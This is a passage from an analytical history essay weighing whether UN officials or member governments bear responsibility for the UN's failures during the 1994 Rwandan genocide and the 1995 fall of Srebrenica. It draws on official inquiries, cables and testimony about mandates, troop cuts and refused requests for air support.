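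Governments had written the rule that UN officials in New York followed when they refused the raid. The Arusha agreement called for a UN force that would help track down arms. Boutros-Ghali proposed that UNAMIR assist in recovering them, but the Council removed that provision, and American amendments weakened the text further. Colin Keating, New Zealand's ambassador, told a US Holocaust Memorial Museum conference that he had asked in October 1993 whether the troops could use force if Kigali became dangerous. American diplomats first offered clearer wording. The next morning they returned with instructions, which he later heard had come from the Pentagon, saying that such clarity would turn the mission into a Chapter VII operation, which the United States would have vetoed. The museum reports elsewhere that permanent members were pressing the peacekeeping department daily to avoid a second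 Somalia. The officials who refused the raid were expecting a reaction from governments that had already objected, on record, to a stronger mandate. The Carlsson inquiry, which was severe about much else, saw no reason to criticize how they read the mandate.

But nothing in the mandate prevented them from telling the Council. Annan and Riza did not brief Boutros-Ghali on the cable, and nobody informed the Council as a whole. In February Booh-Booh asked permission to seize illegal weapons, reporting that the president had done nothing. Headquarters again insisted that this was a job for the Rwandan police. If the mandate was too weak for the danger, only the Council could strengthen it, and the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had asked the Council to do so. No report to the Council alluded to the cable until 31 May.

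Riza said in The Hague that the peacekeeping department could not report the warning to the Council without clearance, because Boutros-Ghali had routed all communication with the Council through one assistant, Chinmaya Gharekhan. David Hannay, the British ambassador, said he had protested to Boutros-Ghali at the time and called the arrangement "a completely disastrous decision". It is hard to blame member governments for a rule that a permanent member's ambassador opposed. The rule may not be a pathology in Barnett and Finnemore's sense either. Boutros-Ghali may have been guarding his own power by controlling what the Council heard, which would make the cause material and internal to the organization.

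### What governments already knew

By 13 January the mission had passed the informant's claims to the ambassadors of Belgium, France and the United States. Two permanent members of the Security Council therefore had the warning within days, as did Belgium, which supplied UNAMIR's strongest contingent. The Secretariat's silence cannot explain what those three governments did next.

The lack of information matters more for the elected members. Kovanda said that for the first week of the killing he knew nothing about events in Rwanda, a country he knew only from collecting stamps. He came to understand a good deal more from a newspaper article of 14 April on French arms sales. Keating said that a UN human rights report from August 1993 had raised the possibility of genocide, but nobody had distributed it to the Council. If members had known its contents, he said, they would have concluded that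 2,600 soldiers under a Chapter VI mandate were not enough.

Perhaps the elected members would have acted differently, but they did not set the limits on the force's size. According to the Carlsson inquiry, the US delegation had suggested a symbolic presence of 100 soldiers, and even France, which wanted a UN force, thought 1,000 would be enough.

According to speakers in The Hague, the New Zealand and Czech cables show that the elected members lacked information and were increasingly annoyed. On 13 April Kovanda reported the Council's "negative reaction" to a letter from Boutros-Ghali about UNAMIR's future. Barnett found in the cables that Council members kept pleading with the Secretariat for options. On 25 April the aid organization Médecins Sans Frontières briefed members on "genocide", and on 28 April Kovanda proposed a resolution that used the word. Two days later the Council settled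 for a statement that paraphrased the Genocide Convention without naming the crime. Riza recalled that non-aligned countries had insisted on this. Rwanda, whose government was carrying out the genocide, was one of them and held an elected seat on the Council that year.

### The first two weeks of killing

Thousands of people fled to UN positions in the first days. About 2,000 of them gathered at a technical school in Kigali that Belgian peacekeepers were guarding. The Belgians left on 11 April, and the soldiers and militia waiting outside massacred many of those who remained.

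On 9 April Annan's department cabled the mission to say that the force could not carry out its mandate and might have to withdraw. Three days later Claes told Boutros-Ghali of Belgium's decision, and Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador, suggested to Washington that it take the lead in removing most of the force. The timing supports Barnett, since officials in New York were thinking of withdrawal before any government is on record as asking for it. But they may still have been expecting a veto, because they had known for months how little Washington wanted the mission.

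Another cable of the same date fits his account less well. Headquarters told Dallaire to help the French and Belgian troops who were evacuating foreigners and let him exceed his mandate if essential, provided he fought only in self-defence. It did not let him do the same to help Rwandans. Staff who valued the rules for their own sake would presumably have applied them to everyone. The exception suggests that officials knew whose lives the powerful governments cared about.

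On 14 April Riza presented the Secretariat's two options to the Council. It could keep UNAMIR without the Belgians for three weeks, or reduce it at once to a small political and military presence. Both depended on a ceasefire. The day before, Nigeria, speaking for the non-aligned members, had proposed that the Council strengthen the force, but the Secretariat gave that option no support. Since the governments disagreed, deference to them does not by itself explain the Secretariat's position.

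Barnett told the conference that he had found no record of the Secretariat passing Dallaire's clear requests for reinforcement to the Council. Hannay agreed that, as far as he knew, they never arrived. Gharekhan kept describing Dallaire as unable to offer options amid the chaos. It is less certain when Dallaire first made the request in writing. According to his memoir, he told one of Boutros-Ghali's advisers on 10 April that he could stop the killing with 4,000 effective troops, but the cable cited in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's transcript is dated 5 May. Between those dates, according to the Carlsson inquiry, he supported the first of the two options and then, on 19 April, argued for keeping at least 250 soldiers rather than withdrawing completely.

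Barnett suggested that the Secretariat might have offered so little because it was overwhelmed, because the field sent it no good options, or because it wanted to discourage intervention. Only the last is his own theory, or close to it. Riza, who was best placed to answer, said he could not remember well enough to try. His memory was certainly unreliable. On the first day of the conference he said that his department had discussed Dallaire's draft rules of engagement "very, very intensively". On the second he admitted that the draft, which would have let UNAMIR act against executions and attacks on refugees, had not received due attention because he and his colleagues had seventeen operations to run. The files show only that headquarters never formally replied to the draft.

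Staff also influenced governments. Boutros-Ghali wrote to the Council on 13 April that UNAMIR's task would become "untenable" unless the Belgians stayed or were replaced. David Scheffer, an American official at the time, said the letter contributed greatly to Washington's instruction of 15 April to seek full withdrawal. Hannay, by contrast, remembered the letter as alarming because it seemed to point towards a war of enforcement. One of Boutros-Ghali's advisers insisted on 14 April that the Secretary-General had "at no stage" favoured withdrawal. Scheffer may be right about the letter's effect, but Albright had suggested removing most of the force before it was written, so it can at most have hardened a position that was already forming.

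### The vote of 21 April

On 15 April the American delegation told the Council that, if it had to decide then, it would accept only withdrawal. Albright listened to Nigeria's ambassador argue against this, called Washington and got her instructions changed. The United States could now accept a much smaller force, the option that Britain and Russia preferred.

By 19 April the Secretariat had also changed its position, and its draft report listed reinforcing the peacekeeping force first among three options. The Council therefore had that option before it voted. Boutros-Ghali's report did not recommend reinforcement, although he later said that his spokesman had made his preference for it clear to the press. Nigeria said that the non-aligned members wanted reinforcement but could not support it because the political will was lacking. Britain called it unfeasible and cited Somalia. All fifteen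 members then voted to reduce the force.

Participants in The Hague could not agree on where the figure of 270 came from. Hannay maintained the Council had only recognized the departure of the Belgian and Bangladeshi contingents, but those departures do not explain so low a figure. UNAMIR had 2,539 troops in March, and without 440 Belgians and 942 Bangladeshis it would still have had 1,157, including 843 Ghanaians who showed no sign of leaving. Dallaire said the Secretary-General had imposed the figure. Keating, who was presiding over the Council and negotiated with the Americans, said it was the only number they would accept.

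Dallaire and Keating could both be right if the Secretariat wrote its lowest option to suit the most reluctant member, and Riza did recall pressure on Dallaire to come down to the absolute minimum. Keating's claim that Washington could have waited a few weeks for the mission to expire is weak, because on 5 April the Council had renewed it for nearly four months, with only a possible review after six weeks. But the United States could have blocked reinforcement anyway, since it had a veto.

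### What happened when the Secretariat did ask

From 29 April the staff changed course while the governments stayed much the same, which reverses the natural experiment. Boutros-Ghali told the Council that the massacres themselves had to be stopped and asked it to consider "forceful action". If his officials' peacekeeping habits had been the main obstacle, the UN's response should have improved quickly.

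The Council took almost three weeks to act. Gharekhan reported on 3 May that no delegation supported enforcement, so this time the officials had the governments' refusal in writing. The Secretariat then partly retreated. UNAMIR's draft plan of 6 May called for measures to stop the killing of civilians, but the paper that headquarters gave the Council three days later referred to "safe conditions" for people in need and ruled out enforcement.

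American diplomats tried to make deployment depend on the parties' consent and to hold back most of the troops until further decisions were made. According to Scheffer's paraphrase of a 17 May cable, Keating wrote that the United States had "essentially gutted" the resolution. Scheffer connected the remark with the April resolution, but the cable has the same date as Resolution 918. The Council authorized the larger force that day, but ten weeks later UNAMIR had a tenth of the authorized soldiers.

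On 20 June, France proposed to lead its own force under Chapter VII, and the Council agreed within two days, with five abstentions. Riza said this puzzled his colleagues, who had heard for weeks that Rwanda had to remain a Chapter VI matter. The Council most likely agreed because a capable government had offered to do the work and take the risk itself.

### How the Carlsson inquiry divided responsibility

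Annan, by then Secretary-General, commissioned the inquiry into events in which he had taken part. Its three members came from outside the Secretariat and sharply criticized his former department. They identified the "overriding failure" as a lack of resources and will, and held the Secretary-General at the time of the genocide, the Secretariat, the Council, UNAMIR and the wider membership responsible. They assigned responsibility more specifically for particular failures.

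| Failure | Where the inquiry placed responsibility |
|---|---|
| The small force and narrow mandate of 1993 | First the Secretary-General and his officials, then the governments that pressed for fewer troops and the Council |
| Poor handling of the January warning | UNAMIR and the Secretariat |
| Weak political analysis | Primarily the Secretariat |
| Treating the genocide as a broken ceasefire | The Secretariat, UNAMIR's leaders and the Council |
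| UNAMIR's disarray after 6 April | UNAMIR's leaders, the Secretariat and the countries that supplied troops |
| The cut of 21 April | The Council |
| The missing troops after 17 May | The great majority of member states |

The first row is the most doubtful explanation of the failure. Dallaire's reconnaissance team had estimated that the job needed 4,500 troops. (Riza later remembered a first request for 8,000, but the inquiry worked from the files.) Officials reduced the figure before the Council saw it because they thought the Council would refuse, and the Carlsson inquiry judged that they were probably right. One can blame them for not telling governments what the job required, but it seems unlikely that a candid request would have produced a larger force from a Council in which the United States had proposed 100 soldiers.

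The emphasis on a ceasefire contributed to the failure, but it raises a problem for Barnett because it was not peculiar to the Secretariat. The Carlsson inquiry called it "a costly error of judgment" and found that diplomats as well as staff had made the error. Kovanda remembered honest colleagues on the Council who confused the fighting between two armies with the murder of civilians behind the lines. Dallaire, who was hardly bound by headquarters thinking, also pursued a ceasefire, because the RPF would not stop fighting until the slaughter ended and the government said it could not end the slaughter while it was fighting.

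### Would an intervention have come in time?

Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist, argues in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001) that military intervention would have come too late to save most victims. By his estimate, about 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda and 500,000 of them died, perhaps half by 21 April. He thinks an American president could not have known before about 20 April that a nationwide genocide was under way, and that a large force would have needed weeks to reach the landlocked country by air. On those assumptions, even the largest intervention he considers would have saved about 125,000 people, a quarter of the dead and far fewer than critics usually imply.

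Scott Feil, a US Army colonel, was more hopeful in *Preventing Genocide* (1998), which drew on a panel of senior officers. He judged that 5,000 capable troops with air support and authority to use force could have prevented much of the killing if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April. His estimate assumes that governments would have had a force ready and decided at once to send it, and that control of the capital would have curbed the killing in the countryside.

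Alison Des Forges's argument in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), her history of the genocide for Human Rights Watch, depends less on an airlift. She argues that the organizers began as a small group and had to win over officials, soldiers and ordinary people, many of whom hesitated. Prompt resistance by foreign troops already in Rwanda, together with firm warnings from abroad, might have discouraged them.

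There were more foreign troops in or near Rwanda than the cut to UNAMIR on 21 April suggests. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's summary, 610 French and 500 to 700 Belgian soldiers were in Kigali for the evacuation, and 280 US Marines were in neighbouring Burundi. Together with UNAMIR, they came to roughly 4,000, the number Dallaire says he asked for. But he had specified effective troops, and many of his were not. The Bangladeshis soon stopped obeying orders, and UNAMIR had only five roadworthy armoured carriers. Dallaire said that he asked the French and Belgian commanders to help him stop the massacres in Kigali and that they flatly refused. Hubert Védrine, then an adviser to the French president, said that nobody had requested this help.

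Evidence from people on the ground supports both sides on the speed of the killing. Jean-Hervé Bradol of Médecins Sans Frontières told the conference that militias had "cleansed" Byumba, Kibungo and Bugesera within three days, which fits Kuperman's account of a rapid genocide. But in Butare, in the south, large-scale massacres began only in late April, so the hesitant officials Des Forges describes still had a decision to make there. Kuperman's date of 20 April seems too late for when outsiders could know that a genocide had begun, since a Red Cross delegate used the word on 9 April and a French newspaper printed it on 11 April. It is more defensible as the date when they could tell how far the killing had spread.

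### Which decisions each explanation accounts for

Member states' decisions explain the size of the original force, the limits of its mandate, the troop cut of 21 April and the shortage of soldiers after 17 May. For each of these, the record contains either a named government's objection or a refusal to supply soldiers. States' decisions also mostly explain why the January raid was refused, because the Council had deliberately removed the recovery of arms from the mission's tasks. The same is true of how the evacuation troops were used, because the Secretariat had no authority over them.

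Bureaucratic culture better explains what officials failed to tell the Council or propose to it. They never asked it to strengthen a mandate they considered too weak for the danger, and they turned to withdrawal on 9 April, before any government is recorded as requesting it. For the first week of the debate, they left reinforcement off their list of options while Nigeria was arguing for it. Deference to Washington or overwork may explain part of this, and we cannot distinguish these from habit using the surviving testimony.

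An earlier proposal for reinforcement would probably not have changed the result in April. Albright's telephone call changed the American position within a day, but only from complete withdrawal to a force of 270, and when the Secretariat did propose reinforcement, the governments declined it. The effect of earlier action in January is less certain, because nobody knows how the elected members would have voted if they had read Dallaire's cable, or whether the United States would have vetoed a stronger mandate once the whole Council had seen that warning.

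## Who was responsible for the fall of Srebrenica?

Srebrenica is a small town in eastern Bosnia. During the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995, it filled with Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims) who had fled nearby villages, and Bosnian Serb forces surrounded it. The UN Security Council declared it a "safe area" in April 1993, and peacekeepers moved in. On 11 July 1995, the Bosnian Serb army under General Ratko Mladić captured the town, and over the next few days executed more than 7,000 men and boys. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that the killings were genocide.

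Mladić and his subordinates are responsible for the murders. The dispute about the UN is over why it did not hold a town it had declared safe. In Rwanda in 1994, civil servants in New York turned down Dallaire's requests. At Srebrenica in July 1995, requests mostly went to army officers whom governments had lent to the UN, so it is often unclear whether the secretariat or a member state was responsible for a refusal.

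### How the Council created the safe area

In March 1993 the French general Philippe Morillon, who commanded the UN Protection Force (UNPROFOR) in Bosnia, visited Srebrenica. The residents would not let him leave, and he declared them to be under UN protection. Former decision-makers who met in The Hague in 2015 to examine the failure traced the origins of the protection policy to this visit (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). The Security Council could do little except support him, according to *De val van Srebrenica*, a follow-up study by the Dutch war-research institute NIOD (van der Bruggen, ten Have et al., 2016).

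*The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), which Kofi Annan issued as UN Secretary-General, gives the fullest account of the Security Council's part. On 13 April 1993 Serb commanders told the UN refugee agency that they would enter the town within two days unless it surrendered. Three days later the Council adopted Resolution 819, which demanded that everyone treat Srebrenica as a safe area "free from any armed attack". The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows force, but it gave UNPROFOR neither troops nor instructions to enforce the demand. After consulting Council members, the Secretariat told UNPROFOR's commander that the resolution did not oblige him to protect the town.

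The UNPROFOR commander had to negotiate with the Serbs who surrounded Srebrenica. Under an agreement of 18 April, the Bosniacs were to hand over their weapons in return for a ceasefire and a company of peacekeepers, although the Council had made its demands of the Serbs. The Secretariat told the commander not to search for weapons too zealously, because several Council members disliked the idea of disarming the Bosniacs. The Bosniacs gave up about 300 weapons, many of which did not work, and UNPROFOR announced that it had successfully demilitarized the town.

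Resolution 824, of 6 May, extended safe-area status to Sarajevo, Tuzla, Žepa, Goražde and Bihać. Gharekhan, Boutros-Ghali's representative in the Council, had warned the day before that each town would need at least a brigade (several thousand soldiers), but the Council sent 50 unarmed observers.

Resolution 836, of 4 June, was supposed to be more forceful. France, Russia, Spain, Britain and the United States sponsored it, and thirteen members voted for it while Pakistan and Venezuela abstained. It gave UNPROFOR the task "to deter attacks" on the safe areas, and avoided the words "protect" and "defend". Peacekeepers could use force in response to a bombardment or an armed incursion, but the same paragraph contained the phrase "acting in self-defence". An officer could take this as permission to fire when the Serbs attacked the town, or only when they attacked him. The resolution also let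 governments use air power to support the force, but did not specify how serious an attack had to be to justify it.

Council members gave different accounts of what they had just agreed. The Russian representative said that UN forces would now stop any attack on the safe areas, with arms if necessary. The American representative called the resolution an intermediate step and expected the Serbs to cooperate. The Venezuelan representative predicted that the areas would not be safe. They could not settle the disagreement by turning to a treaty or rule of law, because nobody had defined a "safe area". Van der Bruggen and colleagues explain that the Council had avoided the better-known term "safe haven" because it would have promised full protection, which the UN lacked the soldiers to provide.

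### 34,000 soldiers or 7,600

Shortly after the vote, the Secretariat told the sponsors the policy would need about 32,000 more troops. The British ambassador objected strongly and wanted something closer to 5,000. None of the five sponsors offered additional troops.

On 14 June Boutros-Ghali gave the Council the Force Commander's estimate that "deterrence through strength" would require roughly 34,000 additional troops. He also described a "light option" of around 7,600, which relied on the threat of air action and could not completely guarantee the defence of the safe areas. Four days later the Council approved the light option in Resolution 844. It provided about 22% of the larger figure and no additional troops for Srebrenica.

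The Secretary-General himself offered the option of 7,600 troops, although people often describe it as what governments granted when the Secretariat asked for 34,000. He almost certainly offered it because he had learned what the sponsors would accept. This anticipated reaction is unusually well documented, since the governments objected in a meeting with the staff who then wrote the report. The Council was also better informed than it was about Rwanda a few months later, when officials cut the estimate before the Council saw it. Here the Council had both figures and a warning about the smaller one, so the governments are mainly responsible for the choice.

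The staff deserve some criticism for making the light option sound workable. In its instructions to UNPROFOR, the Secretariat said that the force would deter attacks essentially by being present. It cited Srebrenica as a place where this had already succeeded, although at that point the Serbs had halted outside the town for less than two months.

By July 1995 Srebrenica's garrison was a Dutch battalion, Dutchbat, with about 150 fighting men. According to the United Nations report, the attacking Serb force had 2,000 men, with tanks and artillery. Everyone involved understood that the peacekeepers could not win without air support.

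### The requests for air support

NATO could provide two kinds of help. Close air support meant bombing the particular forces attacking peacekeepers or a safe area. Air strikes were larger and were meant to destroy part of an army's ability to fight. A request for close air support had to pass through several headquarters, and NATO held a second "key", so its commanders also had to agree before aircraft could attack.

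| Level | Who could approve or refuse | What happened in July 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Srebrenica | Thom Karremans, Dutchbat's commander, made the request | He asked several times from 6 July, and twice doubted its usefulness |
| Tuzla | The staff of Sector North-East passed requests on or sent them back | They approved the request of 10 July; one request stalled for about half an hour on 11 July |
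| Sarajevo | UNPROFOR's acting commander, Hervé Gobilliard, and chief of staff, Cees Nicolai | Headquarters turned down requests from 6 to 8 July and supported that of 10 July |
| Zagreb | Bernard Janvier, the Force Commander, advised; Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's envoy, approved close air support | Janvier put off a decision on 10 July; Akashi approved the request on 11 July |
| New York | Boutros-Ghali held the authority to call for air strikes | He offered it to Akashi on 11 July, and Akashi declined |

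The Serbs began attacking Dutch observation posts on 6 July. Two days later a Serb tank fired on one called Foxtrot, and Karremans again asked for close air support. Nicolai, a Dutch general, discouraged the request, as he had before, and preferred to withdraw the crew. Officers in Sarajevo and Zagreb thought the Serbs wanted only the southern end of the enclave. As the crew drove back, a Bosniac soldier shot at their vehicle and killed a crew member.

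On the day Foxtrot fell, Boutros-Ghali was meeting Akashi, Janvier, Annan and other senior officials in Geneva to review the whole operation. They did not discuss the attack, because nobody had told them how serious it was. They found out by telephone the next morning.

These early refusals may have mattered more than the later ones. Serb officials told the UN that they at first intended to take only part of the enclave, and went on to the town when they judged that UNPROFOR would not or could not stop them. Their word alone is weak evidence, but the report says that documents from Serb sources also suggest a limited initial aim.

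By the evening of 9 July the Serbs were a kilometre from the town and held 30 Dutch soldiers. Akashi and Janvier ordered Dutchbat to block the road and warned the Serbs that NATO would respond if they attacked the blocking position. The warning may have been a mistake, since it could suggest to the Serbs that aircraft would protect only the peacekeepers. UN commanders in Sarajevo sent the UN headquarters in Zagreb a written request for close air support, the first to reach Zagreb. Karremans reported that, in his opinion, using air support in every possible way was not feasible because Serb artillery would retaliate.

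On the evening of 10 July, Serb infantry appeared above the town. Karremans asked for aircraft, and the UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo agreed. In Zagreb, Janvier asked the NATO pilots to be ready in their cockpits but remarked that there were no targets. One of his staff disagreed, citing two tanks and some artillery. Janvier then had his Dutch chief of staff ask the defence minister in The Hague what the Netherlands wanted. The minister appears to have replied that the Netherlands would accept whatever Janvier decided, even if the Serbs retaliated against the hostages. Janvier waited until morning, saying that it was dark and that infantry on the ground were better placed to stop infantry. Karremans had also sent word that aircraft would not be useful that night, though he wanted them ready by six in the morning.

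Around midnight Karremans told the town's leaders that NATO would carry out a massive air strike at six o'clock if the Serbs had not withdrawn. He advised the defenders to stay away from the front line. Nobody in Zagreb had ordered such a strike. At seven the Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers waiting for bombs, while their superiors were waiting to hear that the Serbs had resumed the attack. Staff in Tuzla may have held up a new request because it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax line was down. The aircraft, which had been flying since six, went back to Italy to refuel.

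The request for air support reached Zagreb at about eleven. Janvier recommended approval at noon, and Akashi signed at 12:17. Serb soldiers had raised their flag in the town by 14:07, and at about 14:40 two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their hostages and shell the refugees. The Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, called Akashi to ask him to stop the air attacks, and Akashi did. By then UN headquarters at various levels had turned down at least three requests from Dutchbat, and perhaps five.

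Earlier bombing might not have saved the town. Van der Bruggen and colleagues doubt that aircraft could have defended an enclave in steep, wooded and often foggy country, with civilians and peacekeepers close to the targets. But earlier bombing could have changed the Serbs' decision to continue, if their own account of that decision is true.

### The case against UN staff

According to the culture explanation, UN officials held on to the rules of peacekeeping after the war had made them useless. Barnett and Finnemore use Bosnia as an example of cultural contestation. Many officials thought the UN's authority depended on its neutrality, which it would have given up by protecting the safe areas, while others gave priority to helping people in need. Akashi, a Japanese diplomat who had spent much of his career at the UN, is the usual example of the first group because of his commitment to neutrality.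 He was known to be reluctant to approve the use of force.

The record of July 1995 implicates Akashi less than his reputation suggests. Only one of Dutchbat's requests reached him for decision, and he approved it seventeen minutes after Janvier recommended it. The officers who stopped the others were soldiers on loan from the Netherlands and France who had not spent their careers in the Secretariat. If the UN's bureaucratic culture explains their decisions, they must have absorbed it quickly after joining the mission.

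There is better evidence for a shared outlook. Annan, who still headed the peacekeeping department in 1995, admits in his report that he, Boutros-Ghali, Akashi and Janvier were all "deeply reluctant" to use air power. They feared that bombing would look like entering the war against the Serbs, that they might not be able to stop once they had begun, that it would disrupt humanitarian aid, and that the Serbs might take revenge on peacekeepers. Among the failings of the UN, including his own department, Annan also lists "an institutional ideology of impartiality even when confronted with attempted genocide". This is almost exactly what Barnett and Finnemore mean by pathology.

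The same outlook affected what officials believed and reported. On 10 July an explosion threw a Dutch armoured vehicle off the road, and its crew blamed a Bosniac grenade. By early afternoon the officer in charge had realized that a Serb tank had fired, and sent a correction. The Secretary-General's representative nevertheless told the Security Council that Bosniacs had attacked the vehicle. He also said that the shelling of the town had stopped, but Akashi reported to New York that it had resumed that morning. He did not mention the written request for air support, though headquarters had received a copy. One Council member asked him to check the story about the vehicle, but apparently nobody did.

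No government is on record as asking for this misinformation, and staff concerned only with how member states would vote had no obvious reason to produce it. Although confusion during a battle could explain each mistake separately, the mistakes about the vehicle and the shelling both made the Serbs look less guilty, as one would expect from officials used to treating the two sides as equally at fault. Annan's report criticizes this habit and says that too many people outside the UN shared it.

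Human Rights Watch took a simpler view soon after the event. *The Fall of Srebrenica and the Failure of U.N. Peacekeeping* says that UN peacekeeping officials were unwilling to heed requests from their own forces, and so allowed the Serbs to overrun the town easily. The report is accurate about the requests but doesn't explain why the officials were unwilling to heed them.

### The case against governments

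At the end of May 1995, after the Serbs had shelled Sarajevo, NATO bombed targets near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. The Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas, causing nearly 200 casualties in Tuzla alone. After a second air attack, they took 350 UN observers and soldiers hostage. UN officials then suspended air strikes, and new guidelines put the safety of personnel above the mandate and allowed air power only as a last resort.

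Governments had sent those soldiers and wanted them back alive. Annan writes that many troop-contributing countries shared his department's view of the soldiers' safety. The UNPROFOR commander in Sarajevo, Rupert Smith, noted at the time that the reluctance of his superiors and of key troop contributors meant the UN would always be "stared down by the Serbs". An officer who refused a request in July had good reason to think he was doing what the contributors wanted.

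But he could be mistaken about a particular government. When Janvier asked The Hague on 10 July, the Dutch government left the decision to him. It did not ask for the bombing to stop until the next afternoon, when the town had fallen and the Serbs were threatening Dutch soldiers. The Dutch evidence therefore supports the state explanation for the end of the air attack better than for the delay before it. Janvier does not appear to have asked any other government, including his own.

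The great powers had also disagreed for two years about what they wanted in Bosnia. The United States had no troops on the ground and favoured arming the Bosniacs and bombing the Serbs. Britain and France had many troops there and feared that either step would endanger them. In June 1993 six members of the Council, including the United States, voted to exempt the Bosnian government from the arms embargo, but the other nine abstained and the proposal failed. Governments settled on the safe areas after rejecting each other's stronger proposals. Washington regarded air power as a substitute for sending soldiers, according to van der Bruggen and colleagues, while the Netherlands saw it more as a condition of sending them. Dutch ministers believed that Boutros-Ghali had promised air support when he visited in January 1994, but van der Bruggen and colleagues conclude that he made no firm promise.

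Timing does not show whether bureaucratic culture or member states were to blame, because both UN commanders' reluctance to use air power and governments' objections to it predated the hostage crisis. Commanders had hesitated to use air power, and sometimes refused, in Bihać and Goražde during 1994. The sponsors of Resolution 836 had told the Secretariat in June 1993 that air strikes would endanger peacekeepers.

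The events after the town fell are more informative. Governments met in London on 21 July and decided to threaten the Serbs with much heavier bombing. Boutros-Ghali then took the UN's authority to approve air strikes away from Akashi and gave it to the generals. At the end of August, after a mortar attack on a market in Sarajevo, Smith used that authority, and NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted about two weeks. Once the governments wanted force, Janvier and Smith, who had both been in post in July, used it without a long period of retraining. This is strong evidence for the state explanation. Akashi's removal from the decision suggests that the governments themselves thought his caution was an obstacle.

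### Did the allies secretly suspend air strikes?

The most serious charge against governments is that the United States, Britain and France secretly agreed in May 1995 to stop bombing, and left the Dutch defending Srebrenica with a promise of air support that no longer held. The main evidence is a memorandum of 29 May from Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, which the Clinton Library later released. Lake wrote that "privately we will accept a pause" in air strikes and make no public statement. A handwritten note shows that Clinton approved the memorandum.

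In 2015 the Dutch parliament asked for an investigation, which led to the study by van der Bruggen and colleagues. They found that UN officials in Zagreb and New York had already suspended air strikes on 26 May 1995. The meeting in Washington two days later accepted that decision. The suspension was temporary and did not mention close air support, which Dutchbat had been asking for.

According to a related rumour, Janvier promised Mladić an end to air strikes in exchange for the hostages. Hasan Muratović, a former Bosnian minister, said that the Norwegian mediator Thorvald Stoltenberg had confirmed this to him, but Stoltenberg flatly denied it. Akashi reported a similar claim in June 1995 from Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia. According to Milošević, French president Jacques Chirac had said that Clinton agreed there would be no air strikes that Chirac found unacceptable. Akashi's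 report of Clinton's position therefore relied on both Chirac and Milošević, and Milošević had an interest in persuading the UN that bombing was over.

| Claim | Best evidence for it | Evidence against it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington privately accepted a pause in air strikes | Lake's memorandum, which Clinton approved | None of importance | Strong |
| The three allies made the decision and concealed it from the Dutch | The wording of the memorandum, read alone | UN officials had suspended strikes two days earlier | Weak |
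| The pause ruled out close air support | None in the memorandum | Akashi approved it and NATO aircraft bombed on 11 July | Very weak |
| Janvier traded air strikes for hostages | Second-hand statements | Janvier, the French government and Stoltenberg deny it; Annan's researchers found no support for it | Weak, though not disproved |

The bombing on 11 July is the strongest evidence against a secret ban on close air support, because a ban would have kept the aircraft on the ground. Janvier had NATO aircraft ready on the evening of the 10th and in the air at dawn on the 11th, before anyone knew when the town would fall. This timing counts against the possible reply that the allies allowed a token attack once it was too late to matter.

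Van der Bruggen and colleagues did not have full access to foreign classified files and advised against further research until someone does, so the weak grades could change. However, anyone who knew that the United States had privately accepted a pause could infer that it would not press the UN to be bolder. This gives some support to the explanation that blames member states, and it doesn't require a conspiracy.

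### What three official reports found

The UN, the French parliament and the Dutch government each sponsored a major investigation.

| | UN report, 1999 | French report, 2001 | Dutch report, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The General Assembly | Deputies in the National Assembly, after pressure from Médecins Sans Frontières | The Dutch government, with parliament's consent |
| Who wrote it | The Secretary-General and his staff | Members of parliament from all parties | Historians at NIOD |
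| What they could see | UN files, including classified ones, and interviews | Testimony, some of it in closed session | Dutch government sources, UN files and interviews |
| Main criticism | The Council's half-measures and the UN's own impartiality | A lack of political will in every capital | An ill-considered Dutch mission with an unclear mandate |

For his report (A/54/549), Annan opened files that the UN normally keeps closed. Most interviewees spoke on condition that they not be named as sources, so outsiders cannot check who said what. Annan also could not find out what intelligence member governments had held. He accepted a share of the blame for the UN, but he also wrote that the arms embargo, the aid and the peacekeepers had been poor substitutes for decisive action, and those had been the Security Council's choices. One might expect a Secretary-General to say this, but the published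 votes and troop offers, which nobody disputes, support him.

*Rapport d'information* (André and Lamy, 2001) is the French report, written for a committee led by François Loncle. According to IWPR, a news organization that covers wars and their aftermath, it concluded that the governments in Paris, London and Washington, and even the Bosnian authorities in Sarajevo, had lacked a strong political will to intervene. A majority of the committee also cleared Janvier of making a deal with the Serbs. IWPR's *Srebrenica Evidence Kept Under Wraps* reports that the French defence ministry insisted that he and Morillon testify behind closed doors, so the public could not judge his answers. Hans van Mierlo, the Dutch foreign minister in 1995, later saw part of Janvier's testimony. In IWPR's *Srebrenica's Unanswered Question*, he blames Janvier for refusing air support, and the article says the testimony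 did not explain why none had come.

NIOD's *Srebrenica* (2002) was by far the longest of the three, at more than 3,000 pages. The government commissioned it in November 1996 and promised to do everything it could to open its own sources. NIOD concluded that humanitarian feeling and political ambition had led the Netherlands into a practically impossible mission without enough prior study or a real exit plan. According to the German journal Blätter, the findings led Wim Kok's government to resign a few weeks before an election. A later Dutch parliamentary inquiry also criticized ministers and members of parliament for trusting too much in Boutros-Ghali's assurances about air support.

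None of the three inquiries simply exonerated its sponsor, which makes their agreement more persuasive. All of them describe a mandate that governments would not pay to carry out in full. They agree less about the generals, and each had its best evidence about its own side. NIOD could read Dutch cabinet papers but could not compel French or American officials to release theirs. The UN had the reports its officers sent to one another but no record of what their governments told them by telephone.

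### How the courts divided liability

Courts had to answer a narrower question than the inquiries did, because legal liability depends on whose wrongful act caused a particular loss. The victims' families first had to establish whether Dutchbat's acts were legally attributable to the UN or the Netherlands.

The test is "effective control", which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations. When a state lends soldiers to an organization, their conduct counts as the organization's if the organization has effective control over it. A court looks at who was really directing the soldiers when they acted, and a formal transfer of command to the UN does not settle the question.

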